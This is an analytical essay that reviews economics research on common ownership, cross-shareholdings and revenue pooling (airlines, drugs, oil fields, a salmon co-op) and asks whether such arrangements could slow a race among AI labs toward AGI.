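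A stake slows labs in the Gan-based calculation partly because each lab counts its rivals' losses in a catastrophe. But Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that shared losses do not deter anyone in a winner-take-all race to AGI. A catastrophe would hurt the company that came second as much as the company that caused it, so the loss cancels out when a company compares being first with being second. Tan concludes that a larger possible catastrophe does not restrain the race, and even widens the range of conditions in which companies deploy AGI at an expected loss.

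If Tan is right, a 20 percent stake loses about half of its effect. The part that comes from softening the contest would remain, and Tan recommends sharing the prize, along with making developers liable for harm, to end the race. Tan and Gan disagree about whether one company's delay makes anyone safer. Tan assumes that the rival is about to deploy anyway, so waiting achieves nothing, whereas in Gan's model even one lab's restraint lowers the danger. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that companies can cooperate when they decide before a race begins whether to join it. Stakes that companies arrange early may therefore do more than stakes they arrange in the final months.

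### When some companies stay outside

Few industries would get every competitor to agree to swap stakes. *On the Profitability of Cross-Ownership in Cournot Oligopolies* (Benchekroun, Dai and Long, 2020) examines what happens when only some companies swap silent stakes. In their model, identical companies choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total production rises. Companies with stakes in each other produce less to keep the price up. The other companies respond to the higher price by producing more.

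Suppose two of three companies each take 25 percent of the other. In the model, each of these two insiders produces 11 percent less than it would without the stakes, and the outsider produces 11 percent more, offsetting half of the insiders' combined cut. The outsider's profit rises by 23 percent, while each insider's falls by about 1 percent.

Companies never profit from swapping stakes unless more than (*n* + 1)/2 of the *n* companies in the market take part. In a market of five, at least four must join. Even then, large stakes may be unprofitable. Benchekroun and colleagues find that when six of ten companies join, they gain only if each holds no more than 6.5 percent of each of the other five. When six of eight join, any minority stake is profitable.

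It is hard to recruit companies into a group whose members hold stakes in one another. Papadopoulos (2021) finds that outsiders always gain when other companies form such a group, so each company would like the others to go first. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI might all agree that holding stakes in one another would be good for them, but each might still prefer to stay out while the others joined. Chinese developers would be outside any arrangement among American companies and could gain in the same way.

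It is less clear that outsiders would speed up if the race slowed. A company that cuts production in a market for goods leaves unserved customers for the others, but a lab that slows down in a race also reduces the pressure on its rivals to hurry. When one lab in Gan's model cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two also slow down, though not nearly enough to make up for its lost position. The production model is probably a better guide to subscriptions and computing services than to the pace of research.

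Outsiders also need the means to expand. Benchekroun and colleagues extend their model to oil and other resources that run out. Companies with small reserves cannot increase production for long, and if reserves are small enough, swapping stakes becomes profitable even for a minority of the industry. Similarly, an outside lab that cannot get more chips can't quickly exploit the insiders' restraint. But a lab's computing power can grow during the race, while oil reserves only shrink, so a chip shortage would hold outsiders back only for a time.

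### When fear of a new race holds companies back

Most of these models do not let a company keep changing its speed in response to its rival, but Fudenberg and Koh's model focuses on such reactions. Two companies each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable company is above the threshold, and only then, a disaster could end both companies' profits.

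Each company's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by a smaller amount, β, for each unit of its rival's. Two companies that start level on the threshold can race forever or pace, which here means moving forward together at speed *g* without ever running any risk.

The outcomes that can last depend on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes once the companies are above the threshold. (If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an equivalent constant rate.) The lower of two cutoffs is (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra profit growth that both companies get if they race together instead of pacing. If the hazard is below this, racing is worth the risk even to the two companies jointly. The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, the growth a company gives up if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is above this, a company in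 front gains by slowing down on its own, so racing cannot last.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. At a hazard of 0.9, both companies would prefer to pace, because pacing is worth 0.40 to each and racing is worth 0.345, measured against current profit. But if a company that is slightly ahead expects its rival to race regardless, pacing until the rival catches up and then racing again would earn it only 0.340. That is slightly less than it would earn by racing from the start, so both companies race.

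A threat can prevent this. Each company paces as long as the other does, and if either breaks away, both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each company earns at least as much from pacing as from racing together. It requires the hazard to stay below the upper cutoff, because above it the threat to race would not be believable. (Pacing can still last there, for a different reason: slowing down pays anyway.)

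Secrecy weakens the threat because a company whose new model becomes visible only at deployment can race in private and build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at hazards between the cutoffs, pacing generally lasts only if the delay is short enough. They suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies as one way to shorten it. This is also the first step in Amodei's pacing proposal.

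Equal stakes probably do little to weaken the threat of a new race between two companies that are level. This is an inference from the equations in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which doesn't include stakes. Each company would count its own profit plus *w* times an identical profit, which multiplies the value of pacing and the value of racing by the same number. A new race would therefore reduce that value by the same proportion as it would without stakes. A company that owns part of its rival would suffer less if the rival got ahead, but the threat is of a race in which the two stay level and share the danger.

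For the same reason, equal stakes do not change the lower cutoff. If the hazard is low enough that both companies would rather race together than pace together, owning part of each other gives them no reason to stop racing.

The upper cutoff does move. A company just ahead of a racing rival now loses less by easing off, because part of what it gives up goes to a company it partly owns. The cutoff becomes

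(1 − g)(α − wβ) / (1 + w)

With a rival weight of 0.25 and the numbers above, the hazard threshold falls from 1.0 to 0.7. At hazards between those two values, racing forever is no longer a believable threat, so the worry is correct in that sense. But the threat isn't needed there, because the company in front would now rather slow down even if its rival does not.

Stakes help most against secret racing. A company that builds a hidden lead gains partly at its rival's expense, and if it holds a stake in that rival, it bears part of the loss. At a constant hazard of 0.6, with α, β and *g* as before, pacing without stakes survives a delay of up to about 0.09 units of time, where one unit is how long a racing company takes to gain one unit of capability. With a rival weight of 0.25, it survives a delay of about 0.22, roughly two and a half times as long.

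If one company is far ahead, a stake can give it one less reason to hold back. Each step forward by the follower raises its own profit but lowers the leader's, which the follower also values. With a rival weight of 0.25 and the same α and β, the follower stops wanting to catch up once the leader earns more than eight times as much as it does. It then can't credibly threaten to race if the leader breaks away. The all-pay auction suggests the opposite, that a follower with a stake in the leader is the safest case. The auction is a single contest, with no later chance to punish the leader, so the follower's reluctance only saves effort.

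### Which results fit AI developers

The all-pay auction and Tan's model are most relevant if a tiny lead decides everything. Gan assumes a much milder contest, in which even a year's lead makes a lab only slightly more likely than not to win. Which assumption is closer to the truth may change over time. As long as latecomers can copy the leader, a lead gives little advantage. If AI systems start doing most of the work of improving themselves, a lead of a few weeks could grow on its own, and the contest would be more like an all-pay auction. The case for stakes based on Gan's numbers is therefore strongest now and could weaken as the danger increases.

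In the two-company auction, equal stakes in each other reduce effort whichever company is ahead. A one-way stake can reduce or increase effort, and it can change from helpful to harmful if the leader and the follower swap places. AI companies have swapped places before, which is a reason to prefer mutual stakes, even though they are harder to negotiate between companies of very different value.

The most obvious weakness is that some developers may not participate. A group that includes four of the five large American developers might be profitable for its members, but companies could reasonably refuse to join if they expected a Chinese lab to catch up while they waited.

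Visibility may be the easiest of the four to improve. Evaluators with inside access can report that a rival has started a faster training run, and a company that trusts those reports can wait for evidence before it speeds up. A silent stake can also make secret racing less profitable during the weeks before anyone finds out.

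## Does common ownership change how companies compete and innovate?

The calculations so far assume that managers weigh a rival's profit as heavily as their shareholders' holdings imply. Economists have tested this assumption for about ten years, mostly on large listed companies partly owned by the same investment funds. The weights implied by shareholdings are large. Ederer and Tecu (2025) report in *Common Ownership*, a review of the research, that the average implied rival weight between pairs of companies in the S&P 500 index of large US companies rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017.

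Most of those pairs don't compete with each other, but between competitors a weight of 0.7 would have much of the effect of a merger. Part of that weight probably comes from the flaw Vravosinos identified, which overstates the influence of diversified funds. Researchers, including both reviewers, dispute how much of the rest affects what companies do. Tecu co-wrote the airline study that started the dispute, and Ederer co-wrote a study of executive pay.

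### Airline fares

Airlines make a good test because each route is a separate market with public data on fares, and ownership changes over time. *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017) uses US fares from 2001 to 2014. It starts with the usual index of market concentration, which is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. If two airlines split a route evenly, the index is 50² + 50², or 5,000. The paper then adds a term for common ownership, which multiplies the two airlines' shares by the weight each gives the other. If both weights are 0.4, the term is (50 × 50 × 0.4) + (50 × 50 × 0.4), or 2,000.

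The average across US routes in 2014 was also about 2,000 points. US merger guidelines at the time presumed that a merger was harmful if it added more than 200 points in a highly concentrated market.

Airfares rose on routes where common ownership rose. Azar and colleagues estimate that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. For comparison, the industry's average profit margin in 2015 was 4 percent. Passenger numbers fell on the routes where common ownership rose, so the higher fares aren't explained by investors correctly predicting where demand would grow.

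Azar and colleagues also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another fund manager. Airline shares were too small a part of either portfolio to have motivated the deal. For each route, the researchers calculated how much common ownership would rise if the two portfolios were combined as they stood before the announcement. They then compared fares on routes with large and small predicted increases. The acquisition raised fares by about half a percent. If the effect grows in proportion to common ownership, the same estimate implies that all the common ownership in the industry raises fares by 10 to 12 percent.

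Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, argue that market shares produced the apparent link between common ownership and fares. Market shares depend on fares, so a measure of common ownership built partly from them can move with fares even if ownership has no effect. The three researchers reran the analysis with real market shares and fake ownership data, and the link was still large. It disappeared when they used real ownership data and held market shares constant.

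They also objected that the link became insignificant if they assumed that funds influence managers by threatening to sell rather than by voting. It shrank a great deal if they assumed that shareholders of a bankrupt airline lost either their control or their claim on its profit. At least one major airline was in bankruptcy during half of the period.

The original team, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, found a mistake in the frozen-share test, which they explain in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"* (2022). The mistake arises when airlines enter or leave a route. Suppose two airlines each have half the market on a route and one leaves. The test sets the departing airline's market share to zero but keeps the other's at 50 percent, so the measure of common ownership drops to zero although no investor has sold any stock. When Azar and colleagues counted only pairs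 of airlines that were on the route in both of two successive quarters, fares again rose with common ownership, by more than in their first study.

This answers the objection about market shares, but researchers still largely assume how much influence a fund has over an airline. Ederer and Tecu describe a study by Azar and Ribeiro that instead estimates this influence from airline data. Azar and Ribeiro found an effect on competition, but a much smaller one than the shareholdings imply.

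### Cereal and other industries

*Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2021) reached a different conclusion. It compared a theory in which each cereal maker sets prices to maximise its own profit with one in which the maker also gives weight to rivals' profits, depending on its shareholders' stakes in those rivals. The theories imply different profit margins on each box, and therefore different production costs, since cost is the observed price minus the margin. If a theory is right, the costs it implies should not vary with factors that affect margins but are unrelated to costs.

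Common ownership could have raised prices a lot, but the data better fitted the theory that each maker considers only its own profit. Ederer and Tecu note that the test could not rule out that makers give rivals' profits some weight, but less than the full amount.

Most studies that cover many industries find no effect of common ownership on prices. *Common ownership and competition in product markets* (Koch, Panayides and Thomas, 2021) found no robust link between common ownership and industry profits, prices or other forms of competition with any of the measures tested. In its June 2025 *Common Ownership Study Overview*, the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a US policy group, reported no significant positive link between common ownership and prices in any of 52 industries.

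Ederer and Tecu distrust comparisons of this kind because industries differ in too many other ways. They give more weight to work by Boller and Scott Morton, who studied what happens when a company joins the S&P 500 and index funds buy its shares. Share prices rose more where the change created more common ownership among competitors, which suggests investors expected higher profits.

The evidence on prices fits best with a rival weight that is above zero in some industries and well below the formula's value in most. *A Tale of Two Networks*, by Ederer and Pellegrino, models the whole US economy on the assumption that companies act on their owners' wider interests. According to Ederer and Tecu, the loss from weaker competition in 2021 was 3.5 to 13.2 percent of the total gains from trade, depending on how much say large investors have. If managers mostly ignore their owners' other holdings,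 the loss is smaller, but shared stakes also do less to slow a race.

### How owners influence managers

An index fund buys shares in every company on a list and charges its customers very little. Such a fund seems unlikely to know that an airline is about to cut fares on a particular route, let alone to prevent the cut. BlackRock reported that it engaged with more than 2,500 companies in 2023, which leaves little time for any one company's products. In *The Strategies of Anticompetitive Common Ownership*, Hemphill and Kahan examine whether there is evidence for the proposed ways of influencing managers and whether institutional investors would plausibly use them. Ederer and Tecu list Hemphill and Kahan among those who doubt that common ownership has measurable effects in practice.

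Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2023) proposed a way that common owners could weaken competition without knowing about companies' products or giving managers instructions. Pay that depends on performance makes managers work harder to cut costs. A company with lower costs competes more aggressively, which hurts its rivals. An investor who also owns shares in the rivals has less reason to insist on such pay, and can approve a generous package that varies little with results.

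Data on US chief executives fit this account. Antón and co-authors found that a chief executive's wealth depended 10.5 percent less on the company's performance at companies with high common ownership (the 75th percentile) than at those with low (the 25th). They found the same effect when competitors joined the S&P 500, which increases common ownership for reasons unrelated to pay.

This channel works only if managers would work less hard without pressure from owners. A founder who wants to build AGI before anyone else doesn't need a bonus to hurry, so flatter pay wouldn't reduce that ambition. A less demanding owner might even give such a founder more freedom to race. The finding on pay is therefore weak evidence that common ownership would slow an AI company.

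Some owners do intervene directly. Ederer and Tecu cite thirty cases, compiled by Shekita, in which common owners influenced companies through votes, meetings or pay. Some of these owners called for airlines to cut capacity. In another case, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index-fund managers, voted against the investor Nelson Peltz, who reportedly wanted faster revenue growth at the chemicals company DuPont. The three managers also owned shares in DuPont's competitors, although they could have had other reasons for voting against Peltz.

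Common ownership may also affect competition through shared board members. US law generally prohibits competitors from sharing directors, but in 2016, 16 percent of the companies in a broad US index shared at least one with another company in the same industry. Gopalan, Li and Zaldokas found that a company's prices and margins rose after it began sharing a director with a competitor.

Common ownership may also support secret agreements. *Common Ownership and Collusion* (Abraham, Ederer and Marvao, 2026) found that companies with more reason to value a rival's profit were more likely to join a cartel, and that their cartels lasted longer. But this pattern appeared mainly where the company joined the cartel and that rival stayed out. The equivalent in a pacing agreement would be a company that holds back while a competitor it partly owns continues at full speed.

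### When rivals can copy the research

A company that lowers its price takes customers from its rivals. Research can do that too, but it can also help rivals, because they learn from it. Suppose a project would cost a company 10, earn it 9, and be worth 6 to a rival that copies the results. The company wouldn't do it for its own profit alone, but with a rival weight of 0.25, it values the project at 10.5 and goes ahead. Another project would cost 10 and earn 11, but 6 of that would come out of the rival's profit. The same rival weight reduces its value to 9.5, so the company drops it.

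López and Vives work out which effect wins in an industry where research lowers production costs. The answer depends mainly on the spillover, which is how much a dollar of a rival's research lowers a company's costs compared with a dollar of its own. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a higher rival weight increases research whenever

spillover > 1 / (n + 1)

where *n* is the number of companies. With five companies the threshold is about 0.17, and with two it is 0.33. López and Vives cite an average spillover of 0.4 to 0.5, though it varies widely between industries. At that average, overlapping ownership leads to more research even when there are only two companies.

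Customers don't necessarily benefit, because just above the threshold companies do more research but still sell less, so prices rise. Research and sales both increase only if the spillover is higher still, while profits go up in every case.

If AI research worked like this, shared stakes would speed it up. The earlier calculation based on Gan's race gave the opposite result. Both results follow because a stake moves companies towards the pace that is best for them jointly. The labs in Gan's race go faster than that because each wants the lead and ignores part of the danger. López and Vives's model has no lead to win and no danger, and companies do too little research because others can copy it.

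Frontier AI has some of both problems. Where latecomers can quickly reproduce a new model, a stake gives the leader less reason to worry about being copied and so to hold back spending. Safety research probably spills over even more, since other labs can often use a technique that one lab publishes. Stakes could therefore increase spending on safety research, although Gan's labs responded to more safety research by moving faster.

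Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024), in *Innovation*, found that more common ownership went with more innovation where US companies were close in technology, and with less where they were close in products. They measured closeness in technology by the kinds of patents companies held, and closeness in products by the industries they sold in. IBM and Intel, for example, had very similar technology but hardly competed for customers, while IBM and Apple were close in both.

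Overall, more common ownership went with less innovation at about half of the companies and more innovation at the other half. In an earlier version of *Innovation*, moving from low to high common ownership went with 8.4 percent fewer citation-weighted patents where product competition mattered most. The leading AI labs resemble IBM and Apple. They hire from the same pool of researchers, build similar models and sell to the same customers, so these results don't clearly predict how common ownership would affect their innovation.

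When Antón and colleagues relied only on the BlackRock–BGI merger to test cause and effect, they found limited evidence that common ownership increases patenting among companies with similar technology, and no evidence that it changes research spending. They also found no robust causal evidence that common ownership reduces innovation among product rivals, which is the effect that would slow a race.

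*Common Institutional Ownership and Product Market Threats* gives another reason for doubt. This 2023 study used mergers between financial institutions and found that greater common ownership generally led to more product development and higher investment.

### Investors who drop the runner-up

Venture capital firms are a better guide to common ownership of AI companies than index funds. They own large stakes in a few young companies, often sit on their boards and decide whether to provide the next round of funding. Many back companies that compete with each other. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Taylor, Li and Liu, 2023) studies what happens in the pharmaceutical industry when one of those competitors falls behind.

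The data covered 1,045 drug projects in the first phase of human trials, at 481 US startups with 764 venture investors, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Thirty-nine percent of the startups shared an investor with a close competitor. The venture firm NEA, for example, had invested in both Intarcia and Rhythm Pharmaceuticals, which were testing obesity drugs. By December 2012, Rhythm had moved to the second phase. NEA stopped funding Intarcia, which abandoned its obesity drug and turned to diabetes.

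Taylor and colleagues found the same pattern across the industry. When one project advanced, common owners held back the lagging one, gave the startup behind it less money and steered that startup towards drugs that didn't compete. Other investors often didn't replace the missing money. The effect was stronger where the investor had a larger stake, which fits the idea that control matters. It was also stronger where research was expensive, which is consistent with owners wanting to avoid paying for the same work twice. Finally, it was stronger where there was little other competition, as expected if owners wanted market power for the surviving drug.

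This is the most direct evidence that shared ownership can take companies out of a technology race. Taylor and colleagues think the overall effect on society is probably good, because companies in a patent race tend to spend too much on duplicate research. Drug categories with more common ownership had more approved drugs per dollar of funding, though this correlation doesn't prove common ownership was the cause.

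But the investor stops the lagging company and keeps funding the leader. In an AI race, that would be like going from three labs to two. In Gan's high-risk case, this slows the remaining labs but leaves the chance of catastrophe above one half. Investors may also help start the race, because some back several competitors and wait for one to get ahead. Leccese found that technology startups raised more money when their investor had already backed a competitor. The company backed first was often worse off, unless the investor backed both in the same year.

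The method also depends on companies having few other sources of money. A drug startup that loses its main investor may have to stop. A frontier AI lab needs far more capital, but it can seek it from large technology companies, governments and stock market investors as well as venture firms.

### Keeping newcomers out

Common ownership seems to affect whether companies enter a market more than what they charge once there. When the patent on a drug expires, other manufacturers may sell cheap generic copies, and the original brand can lose as much as 90 percent of its revenue. Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estañol (2025) studied 395 drug markets where patents expired between 2004 and 2014. The American Economic Association's *Shareholder overlap and drug market competition* (2026) reports their finding that about 2.8 generic makers would enter within two years if there were no common ownership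 between the brand and the generic companies, compared with only about 1.6 at the highest level of common ownership in the data. A typical increase in common ownership (one standard deviation) reduced a generic company's probability of entry by about 15 percent.

Even a small weight on a rival's profit can matter here. Suppose a brand earns 100 a year, and a generic maker could earn 9 by entering but would reduce the brand's profit to 10. The brand would lose 90, ten times what the generic maker would gain. If the generic maker gives the brand's profit a weight of 0.1, that loss cancels its gain, as long as no other generic company would enter anyway.

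Airlines may behave in the same way. Ederer and Tecu describe a study by Ruiz-Pérez in which, under the best-fitting model, airlines weighed rivals' profits exactly as their shareholdings implied when deciding whether to enter a route, but considered only their own profit when setting fares. This might explain why researchers who look only at prices often find little effect from common ownership. Entering a route is a large, infrequent decision that a board is likely to discuss, unlike setting the fare on one flight.

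Starting a very expensive training run is more like entering a market than changing a price. If common owners influence AI companies at all, that influence is more likely to show in these decisions than in day-to-day research. However, fewer entrants usually means worse products or higher prices. In a theoretical study, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) found that overlapping ownership reduces entry and harms welfare in most cases, with exceptions mainly where production is much cheaper on a large scale. Frontier AI could be one of those exceptions, since training a model is expensive and each company has to do it separately.

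### Owners who also own the bystanders

A universal owner, such as a large index fund, holds a small part of nearly every listed company. Suppose such a fund owns 5 percent of an AI company and 5 percent of every other business, and that an accident costs the AI company $1 billion and the other businesses $9 billion. The fund loses $50 million on its AI shares and $450 million on the rest. Someone who owned only the AI company would ignore nine tenths of the damage. Unlike a stake in a rival lab, universal ownership therefore gives an investor a reason to care about the part of the hazard externality that falls on other companies.

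The same logic applies to prices. Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, distinguish between the weight a company gives to rivals in its own industry and the weight it gives to companies in other industries. In their model, if an industry produces more, businesses elsewhere gain, so owners with wide holdings want it to expand. The profit margin, as a share of the price, is approximately

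(1/θ) × [*m* + (1 − *m*) × weight on rivals − weight on other industries]

where *m* is the company's market share and θ (theta) measures how easily customers switch between industries. With five equal companies and θ = 3, the margin is 6.7 percent if nobody has outside interests. A weight of 0.25 on rivals alone raises it to 13.3 percent. The same weight on companies in every industry lowers it to 5 percent.

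In the airline data, fares rose with common ownership within the industry and fell with common ownership across industries. Overall, the holdings of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street were associated with lower fares, though not significantly in every version of the analysis. The holdings of other common owners were associated with higher fares.

Common ownership could both restrain and encourage an AI race. A universal owner loses more from a catastrophe than the owner of a single lab does, but also gains more from cheap and capable AI, because most companies in its portfolio can use it. Such an owner might want safer AI without wanting it delayed much. A universal owner also doesn't bear every loss. Harm to people's health, for instance, may hardly affect the value of its portfolio.

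The best evidence that universal owners reduce harm to outsiders concerns carbon emissions. In *The Big Three and corporate carbon emissions around the world*, Azar, Duro, Kadach and Ormazabal (2021) found that the three large index-fund managers focused their discussions on big emitters in which they held significant stakes. Companies in which they held larger stakes later emitted less. Azar and Vives also mention Condon's work on common owners who successfully pressed oil companies to adopt emission targets.

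Cutting emissions can also mean cutting output, and Texas and other states have sued the same three managers over coal. Emissions are easier to track than an AI lab's safety work. A fund can compare a company's reported emissions with last year's, but it would need something like Amodei's embedded evaluators to find out whether a lab had shortened its tests.

Investors with stakes in many companies can also harm outsiders. Ederer and Tecu cite evidence that increases in common ownership lower average earnings at employers that compete for the same local workers. Researchers argue in ProMarket that common ownership can also affect which technologies companies adopt, if one company automates partly to hold down wages at a rival with the same owners.

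### Companies that founders control

Most of this research concerns companies whose largest shareholders are funds, but several leading AI companies have founders with far more power. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes but a much smaller fraction of the shares.

Suppose a founder owns 20 percent of a company's shares but has 60 percent of the votes. A fund holds the remaining shares and votes, and also owns 20 percent of a rival. If control were proportional to votes, the rival weight would be about 0.18. But the fund can never outvote the founder. Azar and Vives therefore measure control by how often a shareholder's votes would decide the outcome, which gives complete control to anyone with more than half the votes. By that measure, the rival weight is zero, however much of the rival the fund owns.

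This is less of a problem for cross-ownership. If the company itself owns part of its rival, the rival's profit adds to the value of the founder's own shares, so even a founder with complete control has a financial reason to care about that profit. Evidence on such stakes also depends less on what index funds do. López and Vives cite several studies of finance and manufacturing that found shareholdings between competitors weakened price competition. These studies provide little evidence about speed or safety.

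Even so, a founder may give a stake less weight than the formula implies. In the calculation based on Gan's race, stakes of 20 percent roughly halved the hurdle. If managers gave their rivals only a quarter of the weight those stakes imply, the hurdle would fall by only about a sixth, to 6.9 percent a month, and the chance of catastrophe in the high-risk case would be about 66 percent instead of 47 percent. The quarter is an illustration, but the cereal study and the estimates by Azar and Ribeiro both suggest that some discount is needed.

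## What happened when rivals pooled revenue or research?

Investors in the common-ownership studies hold shares in several companies but rarely run them. Some competitors have gone further by pooling their income or research. Oil drillers and salmon fishermen did this to end races that were costing most of them money, while American chipmakers did it to catch up with Japan.

### Oil fields and the rule of capture

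An oil reservoir often lies beneath land with many owners. Under the rule of capture in US law, the oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface. Oil flows towards wells, so a company that waits to pump may lose oil to a neighbour. As Libecap and Wiggins (1985) explain in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, companies therefore drill too many wells and pump too fast. Underground pressure falls and gas escapes from the oil, making it harder to move, so some of it stays in the ground permanently. In 1980, the United States had 88 percent of the world's operating wells but produced only 14 percent of the world's oil, though the age of American fields probably explains part of that gap.

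Unitization puts one company, the unit operator, in charge of the whole field. Every company with a lease (the right to drill on a piece of land) gets a fixed share of the field's net revenue, even if it stops drilling.

An example with invented numbers shows why this ends the race. Two drillers, A and B, have equal leases over a field that yields 100 if both pump slowly. Fast pumping draws oil from under the neighbour's land, but it needs extra wells and leaves some oil trapped. After paying for the wells, the drillers earn:

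| | B pumps slowly | B pumps fast |
|---|---|---|
| A pumps slowly | A 50, B 50 | A 15, B 60 |
| A pumps fast | A 60, B 15 | A 25, B 25 |

Without unitization, each driller earns more by pumping fast, whatever the other does, so both do and earn 25 each. Under unitization, they split the total equally. Each gets 50 if both pump slowly, 37.5 if one pumps fast and 25 if both do, so neither has a reason to pump fast. A dollar from B's lease is now worth as much to A as a dollar from A's own lease, so the rival weight is 1.

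The drillers could also end this race with a partial pool. With these numbers, they would have to pool about 45 percent of their net revenue and split it equally. Each would then get 77.5 cents of every dollar from its own lease and 22.5 cents of every dollar from the other's, which is a rival weight of 0.29. Three companies that pooled half of their net revenue would have a rival weight of 0.25, the same as if each owned 20 percent of each of the others.

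It matters that the drillers share costs as well as revenue. Suppose A could spend 6 on injecting water, which would raise the field's revenue by 10. If the drillers split the revenue but each paid its own costs, A would spend 6 to get back 5, so it wouldn't inject the water. If they split the costs too, A would pay 3 and get 5. AI companies that pooled revenue but not costs would have a similar reason to neglect safety work, because each would bear the full cost of its own but share the benefit.

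### Why drillers often failed to agree

Libecap and Wiggins cite estimates from the 1940s that early unitization could raise recovery two to five times in fields where gas is dissolved in the oil. Even so, field-wide units produced only 38 percent of Oklahoma's oil and 20 percent of Texas's in 1975.

In *Oil field unitization*, Wiggins and Libecap (1985) trace most of the failures to disagreement about what each lease was worth. A company learns about its own part of the reservoir by drilling there, and its neighbours can't easily check what it says. On the Prentice field in west Texas, estimates of the rock's porosity, which affects how much oil it holds, differed by 60 to 100 percent. Such disputes helped delay a unit there for nine years. The shares also had to be final, because once a field operates as a unit, nobody can work out whose land the oil came from.

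A company can profit by waiting even if it knows the delay is damaging the field. Suppose companies A and B share a field worth 100, and public data support an even split, but A expects from its own records that another year of drilling will justify a 60 percent share. If a year of racing reduces the field's value to 90, A gets 54 by waiting and 50 by agreeing to an even split now, while B's income drops from 50 to 36. A company with leases all over the field would lose on some of them what it gained on others. Libecap and Wiggins therefore expected large companies to favour early agreement, and small ones with a few very productive leases to hold out.

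Partial agreements saved less than complete ones. On the Slaughter field in Texas, companies formed 28 units and drilled 427 injection wells along the boundaries between them to keep oil from crossing. The wells cost about $156 million and weren't needed for production.

Companies agreed much more easily before anyone had found oil. On federal land, which makes up much of Wyoming, the government encouraged them to form units while they were still exploring and to divide the income by acreage, before any company knew whether that rule would favour it. By 1975, field-wide units produced 82 percent of Wyoming's oil. On older federal fields, where companies had drilled first and negotiated later, talks broke down as they had in Texas. Timing therefore seems to have mattered more than federal ownership.

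Voting rules also affected whether companies formed units. Oklahoma could force every company into a unit once those with 63 percent of the acreage agreed, and about half of the 261 units in one sample lacked unanimous support. Texas required everyone to consent, and until 1949 its antitrust law had effectively prohibited unitization. The companies that resisted private agreements also opposed laws that would have made agreement easier, so the government could not easily step in where bargaining had failed.

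Unitization has limits even when every owner signs. In *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction*, Mohan and Goorha argue that it doesn't always beat competitive drilling, because no contract can cover every future decision and too many owners may be able to block a good decision. Smith and Libecap (2001) explain in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* that fields with both oil and gas are especially difficult. An owner with mostly gas may want to sell it, while an owner with mostly oil would rather pump the gas back underground to keep the pressure up.

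### A salmon fishery that stopped racing

About 100 people hold permits to fish for salmon at Chignik, Alaska. Until 2002, regulators opened the fishery to the whole fleet and closed it once the boats had caught enough fish, so each crew hurried to catch as much as it could before the closure.

The fishermen first tried to form a pool by themselves. According to Knapp's *The Chignik Salmon Cooperative*, the talks failed because the most successful fishermen wanted shares based on past catches and others wanted equal shares. In January 2002, the state's fisheries board got around the disagreement by approving a cooperative that anyone could join. It would receive 0.9 percent of the catch for each member and split its profit equally. Fishermen who didn't join would compete for the remaining fish on separate days.

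Seventy-seven permit holders joined for the first season, and the co-op hired about 20 of them to do all of its fishing. Deacon, Parker and Costello (2010) measured the effects in *Overcoming the common pool problem through voluntary cooperation*, partly by comparing Chignik with five nearby fisheries. The share of permits in use fell from 94 percent in 2001 to 41 percent in 2002. The season, which averaged 66 days without the co-op, became 32 days longer. Crews no longer had to reach the salmon first, so they waited for the fish to enter a lagoon and for low tide to crowd them together. One haul could then bring in 3,000 to 5,000 fish instead of 200 to 300.

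Deacon and colleagues had no data on profits, so they inferred them from the price of a fishing permit, which rose by about 26 percent. They concluded the co-op raised annual profit by at least a quarter, and Deacon, Parker and Costello (2013) increased the estimate to at least a third in *Reforming Fisheries*. Knapp's rough figures suggest the co-op saved at least two fifths of the catch's total value. But some of that saving came from wages, because 130 to 150 crew jobs probably disappeared.

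The co-op also made the fishery easier to regulate. Managers used to guess how long the fleet could fish before it caught too much. With the co-op, they could ask for a certain number of salmon, and the boats would stop once they had caught that many. A group of AI companies with less reason to race might accept a limit on how fast they develop AI just as readily.

The pool also gave its members more market power. The price per pound rose by 28 percent, but Deacon and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from better fish and how much from stronger bargaining. The co-op controlled about 70 percent of the catch and sold nearly all of it to one of the two local processing companies. The other company closed its Chignik plant and supported political efforts to end the co-op.

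The best fishermen generally stayed out of the co-op. Before 2002, those who later fished independently had each taken an average of 1.29 percent of the total catch, compared with 1.00 percent for those who joined. In a survey of 88 permit holders after the first season, 70 percent felt positive about the co-op and 15 percent felt very negative.

In the first two years, the independents as a group received about as much fish as they had caught before. When membership reached 87 in 2004, the formula gave the co-op a full 1 percent per member, and the average independent's share fell from 1.28 to 1.00 percent. Those who remained independent were probably the most skilled, so they had more to lose from a smaller share.

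Two independents had sued in 2002. A state judge upheld the co-op, but in 2005 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that permit holders had to fish for themselves and could not just collect a share of the profit. The legislature could have changed the law to save the co-op but did not, and the co-op ended in 2006.

### Free-riding and fish that breed

Equal shares weaken the incentive to work. In a pool of 77 members, someone who catches an extra $77 worth of salmon gets back only $1. The co-op dealt with this by choosing who fished and paying them separately, at $47,000 each for the full 2002 season. It later added bonuses based on its profit.

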